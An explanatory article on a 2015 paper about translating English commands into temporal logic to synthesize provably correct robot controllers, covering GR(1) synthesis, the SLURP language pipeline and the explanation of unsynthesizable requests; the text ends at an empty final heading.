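# Provably Correct Robot Control from Natural Language: the 2015 Paper by Lignos, Raman, Finucane, Marcus and Kress-Gazit

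## What did the paper set out to do, and what does "provably correct" mean in it?

A robot's controller is the program that determines what the robot does next. Engineers usually write it by hand and then test it. In formal synthesis, a person instead states in a mathematical logic what the robot must do, and an algorithm either constructs a controller that satisfies the statement or proves that none exists. Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (2015), added an English interface to this method. A user types sentences such as "Go to the hallway" or "If you see an intruder, activate your camera", and the system translates them into logic, synthesizes a controller and runs it on a robot or in simulation. When no controller exists, the system explains in English which instructions prevent one from being built. "Reactive" in the title means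 that the robot's behaviour depends on what its sensors detect along the way, rather than following a fixed plan.

Several groups could already synthesize robot controllers by then, but most of their tools required the user to write temporal logic or a "structured English" that accepted only sentences from a fixed grammar. Structured English is easier to read than logic, though Lignos and colleagues point out that its users still had to understand many details of the underlying formulas. When synthesis failed, the user typically learned only that it had failed.

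Specialists have also written rules that conflict. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009), Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas gave ten rules for a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice. Originally, one rule made the robot start herding any cat it sensed unless it was already herding a mouse. Another made it start herding any dog unless it was already herding a cat, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appeared at the same time, the robot could not obey all three rules, so the algorithm produced no controller. They fixed the cat rule by adding an exception for dogs.

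### Who wrote it, and what came before

Constantine Lignos and Mitchell Marcus worked on computational linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania. Their co-authors, Cameron Finucane and Hadas Kress-Gazit at Cornell and Vasumathi Raman at the California Institute of Technology, came from formal methods and robotics.

The robotics side of the work began during Kress-Gazit's doctoral years at Pennsylvania. *Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) presented an early version of the reactive method. The same three researchers published a translator from structured English to robot controllers in 2008 and set out the reactive method in full in a 2009 article. They ended that article by admitting that writing the formulas "requires some experience and is not always intuitive" and saying that they planned to build friendlier interfaces. Finucane, Jing and Kress-Gazit (2010) then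 introduced LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning), a toolkit that accepts structured English, synthesizes a controller and executes it.

Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013) replaced the fixed grammar with ordinary English in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a conference paper by the five authors and Kenton Lee. Their example was a hospital robot, and they also explained unachievable tasks in English. The 2015 article, *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, is the extended version. It adds a user study, a better treatment of negated commands, and feedback on unrealizable tasks, which the robot could complete in some circumstances but not under every permitted behaviour of its surroundings. According to Caltech's record, the article appeared online in November 2014, which is why some later papers give that year.

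### The logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating how facts change over time. Its smallest units are propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment. The controller sets the robot propositions, such as "the robot is in the office" or "the camera is on". Environment propositions, such as "the door is open", reach the controller through sensors. Time advances in discrete steps without end, and a formula is true or false of the whole infinite sequence. Besides "not", "and", "or" and "if", LTL has operators for time:

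- $\bigcirc\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ is true at the next step.
- $\Box\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ is true at every step.
- $\Diamond\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ is true at some step.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\varphi_2$ ("until"): $\varphi_2$ becomes true at some step, and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step before that.

Operators can be combined. For example, $\Box\Diamond\varphi$ means that at every step $\varphi$ is true either now or later, so $\varphi$ is true infinitely often. LTL expresses patrolling a room this way because the robot must keep returning to the room.

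The two main kinds of requirement are safety formulas, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness formulas, or goals, which require that something good does happen. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes them by the finite beginnings of a run. If a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning already contains the violation, and nothing later can undo it. With a liveness property, every finite beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. For example, a robot that has gone a thousand steps without visiting the office has not yet violated $\Box\Diamond\mathit{office}$.

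The 2015 system uses a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A specification in this form is a single implication:

$$(\varphi^e_i \wedge \varphi^e_t \wedge \varphi^e_g) \Rightarrow (\varphi^s_i \wedge \varphi^s_t \wedge \varphi^s_g)$$

The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains requirements on the robot. Each side has initial conditions (subscript $i$), safety formulas ($t$, for the transitions they allow) and goals ($g$). Every goal has the form $\Box\Diamond$.

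The restriction makes synthesis faster. For arbitrary LTL, synthesis time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bloem and colleagues recall that this result put many practitioners off synthesis. Their GR(1) algorithm needs on the order of $mnN^2$ symbolic operations for $m$ environment goals, $n$ robot goals and $N$ states. That is still a lot when $N$ is large, and each additional proposition can double $N$. In 2009 a desktop computer took about an hour to produce a controller with 50,000 states. GR(1) also cannot express some formulas, such as $\Diamond\Box\varphi$, "at some unspecified time $\varphi$ becomes true and stays true", but Kress-Gazit and colleagues reported that they could express most of the tasks they had met, directly or after rephrasing them.

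### A patrol in two rooms

Suppose the command is "Patrol the hallway and office", and a door that the robot cannot open separates the two rooms. There are two robot propositions, *hall* and *office*, and one environment proposition, *door*, which is true when the door is open.

| Part of the specification | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment goal (an assumption) | $\Box\Diamond\mathit{door}$ | The door is open infinitely often. |
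| Robot's initial condition | $\mathit{hall} \wedge \neg\mathit{office}$ | The robot starts in the hallway. |
| Robot safety | $\Box(\bigcirc\mathit{hall} \Leftrightarrow \neg\bigcirc\mathit{office})$ | The robot is always in exactly one room. |
| Robot safety | $\Box(\neg\bigcirc\mathit{door} \Rightarrow (\bigcirc\mathit{hall} \Leftrightarrow \mathit{hall}))$ | While the door is shut, the robot stays in its room. |
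| Robot goals | $\Box\Diamond\mathit{hall} \wedge \Box\Diamond\mathit{office}$ | The robot visits both rooms infinitely often. |

The synthesis algorithm treats this specification as a game between the robot and an opponent who controls the environment. In each round, the opponent opens or shuts the door, as the environment's safety formulas allow. The robot sees the result and makes a move that its own safety formulas allow. The robot wins if it visits both rooms infinitely often. It also wins if the opponent opens the door only finitely often, because the implication is true whenever its left side is false.

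The algorithm computes the set of positions from which the robot can force a win, working backwards from each goal. A robot in the hallway cannot guarantee that it will enter the office on its next move, since the opponent may keep the door shut, but it can wait. Either the door eventually opens and the robot goes through, or the door stays shut forever and the opponent has broken the assumption. So the hallway is a winning position for the goal *office*, provided the robot can continue from there to its next goal, *hall*, and so on round the cycle. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the set stops changing. If the set contains every permitted starting position, the robot has a winning strategy, and the algorithm writes it out as an automaton, a finite list of states with rules for moving between them. Two states are enough for this patrol, with the robot changing rooms when the door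 is open and staying where it is otherwise. Without the assumption about the door, the opponent wins by never opening it, and no controller exists.

The automaton works only with symbols, but a robot needs motor commands. Kress-Gazit and colleagues divided the floor plan into convex polygonal regions and used low-level motion controllers, each driving the robot from any point in one region into a neighbouring region. While the robot runs, the program reads the sensors, looks up the next state in the automaton and activates the matching motion controller. The automaton and the motion controllers together are called a hybrid controller, and LTLMoP builds one for the 2015 system.

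### What is proved

If synthesis succeeds, every run of the automaton provably meets the robot's requirements for any environment behavior that satisfies the assumptions. Testing could not establish this, because the runs are infinitely long and usually infinite in number. The guarantee extends to the moving robot if its motion controllers can carry out every transition the automaton may require.

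Kress-Gazit and Raman, two of the paper's five authors, later explained the scope of the guarantee in *Synthesis for Robots* (2018), a review of the field written with Lahijanian. They define correctness as satisfying the specification "at the level of abstraction of the model" in any environment that the model covers, which "does not mean that a robot will never fail". The algorithms in the review are sound, meaning that any controller they find is correct. Most are also complete, meaning that they will find a controller if one exists for the model. For GR(1), failure to find a controller therefore proves that the task as stated is impossible.

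This correctness depends on the specification's assumptions about the environment. If the patrol robot's door jams for good, one of those assumptions is false. The robot can then stand in the hallway indefinitely and its controller still counts as "correct", because an implication is true whenever its premise is false.

### What is not proved

The proof concerns sensor readings, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues assumed in 2009 that the sensors are perfect. Some sensor errors are detectable. In one of their examples, a robot looks for Nemo in four of twelve regions and is assumed unable to newly detect him anywhere else. If the sensor newly reports him in one of the other eight, the automaton has no transition to follow. An error that the assumptions permit is worse, because the automaton cannot detect it. If a faulty sensor reads "open" at a closed door, the patrol robot will head straight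 for the door.

The model may also fit the world badly. If someone picks the robot up and puts it down in another region, the 2009 program would most likely halt. Timing can also be a problem. LTL counts steps, not seconds, and in the 2009 implementation the robot sometimes switched an action on or off only when it entered its next region, some time after the sensor reading had changed. Synthesis works on a discrete abstraction, a simplified model of rooms, sensors and actions. If the abstraction has too much detail, synthesis becomes intractable, and if it has too little, Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn in the 2018 review, synthesis "can no longer provide realistic guarantees". They name humanoid robots as a hard case and concede that synthesis was not yet in wide use. The 2015 system also does not diagnose failures caused by the robot's physical dynamics.

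Finally, the proof starts from the formula, and the formula may not express what the user wanted. For example, a robot can satisfy a GR(1) specification by preventing the environment from reaching its goals, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues noted in 2009. Suppose that the door in the patrol example stays shut whenever the robot's warning light is on, and that the specification includes this fact as an environment safety formula. If the robot leaves its light on forever, the door never opens, the assumption $\Box\Diamond\mathit{door}$ fails, and the robot satisfies the specification without patrolling. A person who writes formulas by hand can look out for such cases, but in the 2015 system a program writes the formulas from the sentences of users who may not know temporal logic. Lignos and colleagues made that program deterministic and tested it on inexperienced users, but they have no theorem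 that connects the English sentence to the formula.

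## How does SLURP turn an English command into temporal logic?

SLURP (Situated Language Understanding Robot Platform) is the language component of the 2015 system. It translates the user's typed sentences into a GR(1) specification, which LTLMoP uses for synthesis. Its early stages are existing general-purpose language tools built by other researchers, while the later stages, which translate a command's meaning into logic, are specific to SLURP.

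### What the user may type

By "natural language", Lignos and colleagues mean whatever a person would type without knowing what the system can process, as if giving simple, clear instructions to someone else. SLURP has no fixed list of sentence patterns, and it takes its vocabulary from a large general database of English verbs. The list of things the robot can do is much shorter. The 2015 version covers:

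- going to a place once ("Go to the hallway")
- patrolling one or more places ("Patrol the hallway and office")
- searching a place and reacting to whatever is there ("Search the hallway")
- following someone ("Follow me")
- switching devices on and off ("Activate your camera")
- carrying things ("Carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms")

SLURP can map many wordings to the same action, so "carry", "lug" and "haul" all count as one command. Users can also combine any command with a condition ("If you hear an alarm..."), a negation, "and", or "all". For "all" to work, whoever sets up the scenario has to tag the members of the set in advance. "Go to all patient rooms" then expands into a separate command for every room tagged "patient".

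### Finding the verb and its arguments

For the command "Go to the hallway", the Stanford tagger first labels each word with its part of speech, so that "go" is a verb in its base form and "hallway" is a noun. The Bikel parser then groups the words into a tree, where the noun phrase "the hallway" is inside the prepositional phrase "to the hallway", which is inside the verb phrase "go to the hallway". The tree also shows what "never" applies to in "Never go to the lounge", and that both rooms belong to the same verb in "Go to the lounge and kitchen". A simpler program that searched for keywords such as "go" and "hallway" would have trouble with those two sentences.

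The tree for "Go to the hallway" has no subject, because English imperatives leave it out. SLURP restores it with a program that Gabbard, Marcus and Kulick (2006) presented in *Fully Parsing the Penn Treebank*. They modified Bikel's parser so that it also marks what each phrase does in the sentence. In "The luxury auto maker last year sold 1,214 cars", for example, two noun phrases come before the verb, and the parser has to mark the first as the subject and the second as an expression of time. A second stage then adds elements that the sentence leaves unspoken. Most of this stage consists of statistical classifiers, which Gabbard and colleagues trained on text from the *Wall Street Journal*, but one step is a simple rule: if a clause has no subject, insert an empty one. In simplified form, the result for the hallway command is:

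`(S (NP-SBJ *) (VP go (PP to (NP the hallway))))`

Here `S` is the sentence, `NP-SBJ` is the subject and the asterisk stands for the missing word. The command now has the same structure as a statement such as "A patient is in r1", so the next stage can process both the same way. Most language-processing systems skipped this step. Gabbard and colleagues attributed this to the standard accuracy measure for parsers, which leaves out unspoken elements and so gave developers little reason to recover them.

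SLURP next searches the tree for clauses with a subject and a verb phrase, and looks up each verb in VerbNet, a University of Colorado database. VerbNet groups verbs into classes that share sentence patterns and aspects of meaning. One extension brought it to 3,769 verbs in 274 top-level classes. Each class has a set of frames, which are patterns showing which roles can accompany a verb and where they appear in the sentence. The Agent is usually the person or animal that acts, the Theme is the thing that moves or has a location, and the Source and Destination are where a movement starts and ends. SLURP assigns phrases to roles according to their grammatical type and position in the tree.

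In the hallway command, the Agent is the unspoken subject (the robot), the verb is "go", the preposition is "to" and the Location is "the hallway". "Carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms" fills more roles, with "meals" as Theme, "the kitchen" as Source and "all patient rooms" as Destination. A conditional sentence matches two frames. In "If you see an intruder, activate your camera", SLURP makes the frame for seeing a condition on the frame for activating.

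### Generating the formulas

VerbNet frames include a semantic description of their own, with predicates such as "motion" and "contact" for the different stages of an event. SLURP gets its temporal logic elsewhere. Lignos and colleagues assigned each command a combination of macros, which are templates that turn a proposition $x$ into formulas. The three basic macros are:

$$\text{goal}(x) = \Box\Diamond x$$

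$$\text{memory}(x) = \Box\big(\bigcirc\mathit{mem}_x \Leftrightarrow (\mathit{mem}_x \vee \bigcirc x)\big)$$

$$\text{alo}(x) = \text{goal}(\mathit{mem}_x) \wedge \text{memory}(x)$$

The name "alo" is short for "complete at least once", and $\mathit{mem}_x$ is an additional robot proposition that records whether $x$ has ever been true.

"Patrol the hallway" uses only the first macro and becomes $\Box\Diamond\mathit{hall}$, like the goals in the two-room patrol. "Go to the hallway" requires only one visit. The obvious formula would be $\Diamond\mathit{hall}$, but GR(1) allows only goals that recur forever. SLURP therefore requires that, infinitely often, the robot has a memory of having been in the hallway. Lignos and colleagues admit in a footnote that this translation is "arguably unintuitive" and attribute it to the restriction to GR(1).

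The complete translation of "Go to the hallway" is $\text{alo}(\mathit{hall})$ together with the initial condition $\neg\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{hall}}$. Suppose that the robot starts in the kitchen and has to cross the lounge to reach the hallway:

| Step | Robot's location | $\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{hall}}$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | kitchen | false | The initial condition makes it false. |
| 1 | lounge | false | It was false before, and the robot is not in the hallway. |
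| 2 | hallway | true | The robot is in the hallway. |
| 3 | lounge | true | It was already true. |
| 4 | kitchen | true | It was already true. |

The memory becomes true at the same step as the visit, because the formula compares the next value of the memory with the next location. It then stays true, so the goal $\Box\Diamond\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{hall}}$ requires nothing more of the robot. Under "Patrol the hallway", the robot would have to go back to the hallway after leaving it.

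All the parts of the translation are necessary. The controller sets the memory proposition, so without the memory formula it could switch the memory on and leave the robot in the kitchen. Without the initial condition, the memory could be true from the start. A robot that is already in the hallway when it receives the command must also be there at some later step, because the memory is false at step 0 whatever the robot's location. Staying there for one more step is enough.

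### Negation

Putting "not" in front of the formula for "Go to the hallway" would mistranslate "Don't go to the hallway". That formula has two parts, the goal and the definition of the memory, and its negation is true if either part is false. A robot could satisfy the negation by visiting the hallway and not recording the visit.

Another option is to keep the definition and negate only the content of the goal, giving $\Box\Diamond\neg\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{hall}}$: infinitely often, the robot has no memory of having been in the hallway. Since the memory never turns false again once it is true, this would keep the robot from going there, but it takes a goal and an extra proposition to express a simple ban. SLURP instead generates the safety formula

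$$\Box\neg\mathit{hall}$$

which means that the robot is never in the hallway.

Negating the content of the goal would not work for patrolling. "Don't patrol the hallway" would become $\Box\Diamond\neg\mathit{hall}$, which requires only that the robot be outside the hallway infinitely often. A robot that alternates between the hallway and the office forever satisfies both that formula and "Patrol the hallway". The designers therefore have to choose what a negative command means, because logic alone doesn't determine it. In SLURP, negative commands always produce safety formulas, even when the positive command produces a goal.

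Negation is easier when the positive command already produces a safety formula. "If you see an intruder, activate your camera" becomes

$$\Box(\bigcirc\mathit{intruder} \Rightarrow \bigcirc\mathit{camera})$$

and "If you see an intruder, do not activate your camera" becomes

$$\Box(\bigcirc\mathit{intruder} \Rightarrow \bigcirc\neg\mathit{camera})$$

The only change is a "not" before *camera*. The program has to put it there, because negating the whole first formula would wrongly require an intruder to appear at some point while the camera is off.

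Lignos and colleagues considered the general problem of negation unsolved. They proposed compiling a list of common actions that would give the type of formula to produce for the positive and negative forms of each.

### One reading for each sentence

An English sentence often has several possible readings, and SLURP chooses among them by fixed rules. If more than one VerbNet frame matches, it takes the frame that fills the most roles. For example, "carry" has a frame with a Source and a frame without one. The frame without a Source would suit a user who has already said "The meals are in the kitchen" and only needs to say where they should go. When the sentence contains "from the kitchen", both frames match, and SLURP uses the one with the Source.

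Each command has a fixed meaning. "Go to" a room always means to visit it at least once, whatever the room and whatever the user said before. The tagger and parser are statistical, but the semantic stage applies its rules deterministically to a single parse tree. It does not estimate which reading is more likely in the circumstances or prompt the user to choose between two readings.

The main argument for this design is that it makes the system predictable and lets it report problems early. Lignos and colleagues thought it essential in urgent work, such as search and rescue, to report any errors before the robot starts to act, a principle they call "failing fast". If SLURP cannot match a verb to any action, it reports that it has no way to carry out the verb. If it finds a match but an argument is missing, as when a user tells the robot to move without naming a place, it reports the missing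 argument.

They also contrast their approach with systems that learn from examples how words relate to actions. Researchers had typically trained and tested those systems on one kind of command, such as navigation, and checked them one utterance or sequence of actions at a time. A SLURP specification can mix many kinds of action, and the formulas from all its sentences have to work together. But someone has to specify in advance how words correspond to the robot's abilities.

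SLURP can still fail to understand a command even though its rules are fixed. A user who types "turn on your camera" may get an error, even though "activate your camera" would have worked, because the tagger often mislabels small words such as "on". Such failures are a nuisance, but the user sees the error and can rephrase the command.

A complete but wrong reading is more dangerous because it produces no error message. Suppose a user types "Go to the hallway" and wants the robot to stay there. The formulas allow the robot to enter the hallway and leave at once. Or suppose a user types "If you see an intruder, activate your camera" and expects the camera to keep recording after the intruder has left the room. The formula requires the camera to be on while the robot senses an intruder, but allows it to be on or off at any other time. In both cases, synthesis can succeed and produce a controller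 that provably carries out a different task from the one the user intended. The user can discover the difference only by inspecting the translation or watching the robot.

### The generation tree

To make inspection possible, SLURP records how it arrived at each formula. Lignos and colleagues named this record the generation tree and presented it as a new feature of their system. Each sentence has its own tree, with the user's words at the top and the formulas at the bottom. The tree for "Go to the lounge" looks like this:

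- Go to the lounge.
  - Command: go; Location: lounge
    - Visit "lounge."
      - $\Box\Diamond\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{lounge}}$
      - $\Box(\bigcirc\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{lounge}} \Leftrightarrow (\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{lounge}} \vee \bigcirc\mathit{lounge}))$
    - Initially, "lounge" has not been visited.
      - $\neg\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{lounge}}$

SLURP writes the lines in the middle as it generates the formulas. They help people who cannot read temporal logic, especially in checking that SLURP has identified the right action and room. They are less useful for checking timing. "Visit 'lounge'" does not specify whether one visit is enough or whether the robot may leave afterwards, so the user would have to read the formulas to find out.

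The system can also read the tree from the bottom up, from formulas to English, to answer the question "What are you doing?" while the robot is moving. During synthesis, the algorithm labels every state of the automaton with the number of the goal the robot is pursuing in that state. When the user asks, the system looks up the current state's goal, finds its formula in the tree and takes the English description above it. If the goal is to visit the lounge, the answer is "I'm currently trying to 'visit lounge'." The system uses the same link from formulas to sentences to explain why a specification has no controller.

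The robot's answer can be more specific than the original command because it comes from the middle of the tree. SLURP expands "Follow me" into a separate goal for each room, so the robot can report which room it is trying to reach. "Go to all patient rooms" likewise has a branch for every room.

The robot's answers don't always explain its behavior, although Lignos and colleagues say users can ask why it is doing something. In one example, the user tells the robot to start in the hallway, go to the kitchen and stay out of the dining room. The shortest route leads through the dining room, so the robot takes a longer one through the study. When asked what it is doing, it replies that it is trying to "visit kitchen". This answer confirms the goal, but a user puzzled by the detour would still have to remember the ban on the dining room.

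### Adding a new command

SLURP's tagger and parser already cover general English, so a new verb does not require a new grammar. For their user study, Lignos and colleagues needed a robot that could defuse bombs, but VerbNet did not contain "defuse". They added the verb and its arguments to the database by editing an XML file, then linked it to a simulated device with the same name. Many other verbs need only a similar entry that maps them to a device or to the goal or "at least once" macro. Penn Natural Language Processing, the university's research group, has published SLURP's Python code under an open-source licence and last updated it in January 2014.

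"Carry" takes much more work, because no single macro describes it. Someone who knows temporal logic has to write formulas that make the robot pick things up at the source and drop them at the destination. The formulas must also prevent it from picking something up when it is already holding something, or dropping when its hands are empty. The rule against picking up while holding could be written as $\Box(\mathit{holding} \Rightarrow \neg\bigcirc\mathit{pickup})$. The expert does this once for each command, and afterwards any user can type "carry" without seeing the logic.

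Lignos and colleagues suggested that future systems might learn such mappings automatically, but expected difficulties with details such as tense (whether a formula refers to the current step or the next one). In the camera rule, both propositions refer to the next step, so the camera is on as soon as the robot senses the intruder. If a learned mapping produced $\Box(\mathit{intruder} \Rightarrow \bigcirc\mathit{camera})$ instead, the camera could come on one step late.

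## What happens when a request cannot be carried out?

When LTLMoP finds that a specification is unsynthesizable, meaning that no controller exists for it, it determines whether the environment contributes to the failure. If a specification is unsatisfiable, the robot fails whatever its surroundings do, as when it is ordered to patrol two rooms with no route between them. If a specification is unrealizable, the robot could succeed in some circumstances, but the environment can make it fail through permitted behavior, such as keeping a door shut.

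In both cases the robot can fail by deadlock or by livelock. In deadlock, it reaches a state where every possible move breaks a safety requirement. In livelock, it can keep moving forever without breaking a safety requirement, but there is at least one goal it can never reach.

### Three requests in a hospital

Lignos and colleagues illustrate these failures with a robot in a small hospital, which has six patient rooms, three hallways, a kitchen, a lounge and a closet. In one example, the user bans the camera in "restricted areas", which are all the rooms except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen. The user also tells the robot to avoid the lounge and to start in hall c, and adds "Always activate your camera."

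The camera has to be on from the robot's first move. In one step from hall c, the robot can stay where it is or enter hall n, hall w or the lounge. It is not allowed to film in any hallway or enter the lounge, so it has no permitted move, which is deadlock. Nothing in the environment could change this, so the request is unsatisfiable.

The system's explanation includes all four sentences. Without "Avoid the lounge", the robot could switch the camera on while moving into the lounge, where filming is allowed. The starting place matters because a robot that started in the closet could stay there and film forever. The explanation includes only some of the individual formulas. The camera ban expands into one formula for each of the nine restricted rooms, and only the three for the hallways appear. One listed item, that the robot does not begin in the lounge, looks redundant because it already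 follows from the robot beginning in hall c.

In another example, the robot starts in the closet and has to carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms without entering the public rooms, which are the lounge and hall c. The robot can obey the ban forever by staying in the closet, so there is no deadlock. But it cannot deliver all the meals without passing through hall c, and no change in the environment would open another route, so this is unsatisfiable livelock. The system analyzes one goal at a time, and here it reports that the ban on hall c prevents delivery to room r1. If some other restriction blocked a different room, the user would find out only after fixing this one.

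The commands "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" are unrealizable together. The robot can obey both as long as the user stays out of the kitchen. If the user goes in and stays there, the robot can still move around the rest of the hospital, but it can never reach the user.

### Finding a minimal core

LTLMoP's earlier analysis could identify a blocked goal, but it then highlighted all the safety requirements, including irrelevant ones. To narrow this down, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, defined a minimal core. For a specification $\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s$, with assumptions $\varphi_e$ and robot requirements $\varphi_s$, it is a part $\varphi_s^*$ of the requirements such that:

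- $\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s^*$ is unsynthesizable, and
- $\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s'$ is synthesizable for every $\varphi_s'$ that is a strictly smaller part of $\varphi_s^*$.

The assumptions stay fixed throughout. A core is "minimal" if nothing can be removed from it, though a smaller core may exist.

The most general way to find a core is to remove safety requirements one at a time and test the rest. Suppose the user types "Don't go to the kitchen", "Visit the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera". The visit produces the goal $\Box\Diamond\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{kitchen}}$ and a safety formula that defines the memory. The algorithm keeps the goal and the starting state in place and goes through the safety formulas:

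| Formula taken out | What happens without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $\Box\neg\mathit{kitchen}$ | The robot can visit the kitchen, so a controller exists. | Put it back |
| $\Box(\bigcirc\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{kitchen}} \Leftrightarrow (\mathit{mem}_{\mathit{kitchen}} \vee \bigcirc\mathit{kitchen}))$ | The robot can switch the memory on without a visit, so a controller exists. | Put it back |
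| $\Box\bigcirc\mathit{camera}$ | The kitchen is still off limits, so no controller exists. | Discard it |

The core consists of the goal, the ban and the definition of the memory. The formulas that describe the map are also safety requirements, and the algorithm discards them for the same reason it discards the camera rule.

One pass is enough, because removing requirements can never make a possible task impossible. Suppose the algorithm put formula $j$ back because a controller existed without it. The algorithm may have discarded more formulas after that, so the final set without $j$ contains only formulas from the set it tested. The controller for the tested set therefore also satisfies the final set without $j$. The same is true of every formula the algorithm kept, so none can be removed from the final set without making the remaining requirements satisfiable.

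A specification can have several minimal cores, and Raman and Kress-Gazit note that which one is found depends on the order of removal and the starting state. For example, if a user types both "Don't go to the kitchen" and "Avoid the kitchen", the algorithm discards whichever ban it tests first and reports the other. The task is still impossible after the user deletes the reported sentence.

Most of the specifications that Maoz and Shalom (2021) tested in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* had more than one core, which suggests that this is common. Their example of a lift serving three floors has six. The lift must visit every floor infinitely often, but it may not move up unless someone has pressed a button, so the environment wins by never pressing one. Only the rule against moving up appears in all six cores, so it is the only requirement whose removal or weakening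 could fix the specification by itself. Their algorithm, Punch, finds all the cores and the requirements they share.

Removal is also slow because every safety requirement needs a synthesizability test. With $k$ safety requirements, $m$ environment goals, $n$ robot goals and $N$ states, Raman and Kress-Gazit give a time bound of $O(k(mnN)^3)$, based on the 2006 version of the GR(1) algorithm. Maoz and Shalom's QuickCore algorithm reduced the time by removing goals first, since specifications with fewer goals are usually much faster to test. It outperformed earlier methods in almost all their comparisons.

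### Using a satisfiability solver

LTLMoP tries to avoid repeated tests by using a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a formula without time operators true. If there are none, the solver can return a minimal set of conflicting clauses. To remove the time operators, LTLMoP "unrolls" the specification, giving each proposition a separate copy for each time step. Suppose that a robot must start in the kitchen, avoid the kitchen and keep its camera on. Writing $k_i$ and $c_i$ for "in the kitchen" and "camera on" at step $i$, the unrolled formula begins

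$$k_0 \wedge \neg k_0 \wedge c_1$$

The solver returns $k_0 \wedge \neg k_0$, and the program traces this back to the first two instructions.

For deadlock, LTLMoP adds steps until the solver finds a conflict. The solver must eventually find one because the robot runs out of moves. For livelock, LTLMoP picks a number of steps and requires the goal to be true at the last one.

Unrealizable specifications need an extra stage because the solver can also choose values for the environment's propositions. For "Follow me", it could choose values in which the user never enters the kitchen, and so find no conflict. Testing every possible sequence of environment inputs would take exponentially many formulas. LTLMoP instead computes the environment's winning strategy in the synthesis game, called a counterstrategy, and fixes the inputs to match it. In one of Raman and Kress-Gazit's examples, a robot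 that senses a person must stay where it is, but must also not be in room r5. The counterstrategy is to make a person appear while the robot is in r5. With that input fixed, the solver needs to check only one step ahead to find the two conflicting rules.

Livelock is harder to analyze because the result depends on how many steps LTLMoP considers. In another example, the robot must cross a building from one end to the other, but it may not enter r5 while it senses a person. The environment can prevent this by making the sensor report a person at every step. If LTLMoP unrolls the formulas for eight steps or fewer, the core contains only the map, because the robot could not reach the goal in that time even through r5. At nine steps, the ban on r5 appears in the core. The shorter analysis is correct about what the robot can do in eight steps, but it gives the user the wrong reason for the failure.

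Raman and Kress-Gazit knew of no efficient way to find the right number of steps. They used 15 for most of their examples and suggested basing the number on the longest distance between two states in the counterstrategy. For livelock, the method also works only if a single sequence of inputs defeats the robot no matter what the robot does. If the environment has to react to the robot's moves, LTLMoP goes back to removing requirements one at a time.

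Most solver calls took less than a millisecond, compared with about five milliseconds for each synthesizability test in one livelock example. But each solver call took about a minute when a ban on r5 replaced "Avoid the kitchen" in the "Follow me" specification.

### Explaining the conflict to the user

SLURP uses the generation tree, its record of which sentence produced which formula, to translate a core back into English. For the kitchen request, it names the blocked goal, "Visit 'kitchen'", and the sentence that goal came from. It then lists the sentences that produced the safety formulas in the core. The command to visit the kitchen appears again in this list because it also produced the definition of the memory. The explanation does not mention the camera.

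For unrealizable requests, the system also offers an interactive game in which the user plays the robot and the program plays a hostile environment. At each step, the user sees the current goal and the state of the environment, then chooses where the robot goes and which devices are on. In the "Follow me" example, the program puts the person in the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the game blocks the move and displays "Avoid the kitchen" as the reason. To find the reason, the program gives the solver the current state, the attempted next state and all the robot's safety requirements, and the solver returns the part that conflicts. An earlier version blocked illegal moves without explaining them.

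Lignos and colleagues conclude that users can debug impossible requests "efficiently" with a minimal core in English, but they demonstrated the explanations only on their own examples. Their user study measured how well SLURP interpreted commands, not whether people could use a core or the game to correct an impossible one. The explanations cover only conflicts in the logic, not the robot's physical limits.

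### Dropping a restriction or adding an assumption

Lignos and colleagues give two ways to repair the "Follow me" request. The user can drop "Avoid the kitchen", which lets the robot follow the person anywhere, or keep it and add the assumption that the person will never enter the kitchen. Either change makes the specification synthesizable, but with the added assumption, the guarantee no longer applies if the person walks into the kitchen.

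In the extreme case, an assumption that can never be true makes any request synthesizable and the guarantee worthless. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) explains that researchers who automate this kind of repair therefore usually look for the weakest assumption that works. Alur, Moarref and Topcu presented a common method in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013). The program uses the counterstrategy to propose assumptions that rule out the environment's winning moves, then tests the specification again. If it is still unrealizable, the program repeats the process with the new counterstrategy.

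In *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (2014), DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues, including Kress-Gazit, applied automatic repair to the physical failures that the 2015 system could not diagnose. In their example, a robot must visit two rooms and avoid the door between them when it is closed, but its inertia may prevent it from stopping if the door closes just ahead of it. One repair is to assume that the door never closes when the robot is within a meter of it. This makes the task possible, but someone has to make sure that the assumption holds. DeCastro and colleagues warned that revisions made without the user might not capture the original intent, and proposed explaining each one in a simple statement.

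A controller may also exploit a new assumption by making it false, as the patrol robot does when it keeps its door shut by leaving its warning light on. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, built a tool that checks for assumptions the controller could break, and inspects each finished controller for deadlocks and for cycles from which it cannot reach the goal. They compared several ways of writing specifications for robots that retry failed actions. With some of them, synthesis succeeded but the controller could get stuck in such a cycle. The tool blocks deployment of a controller when it confirms any of these defects.

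### Robots that ask before acting

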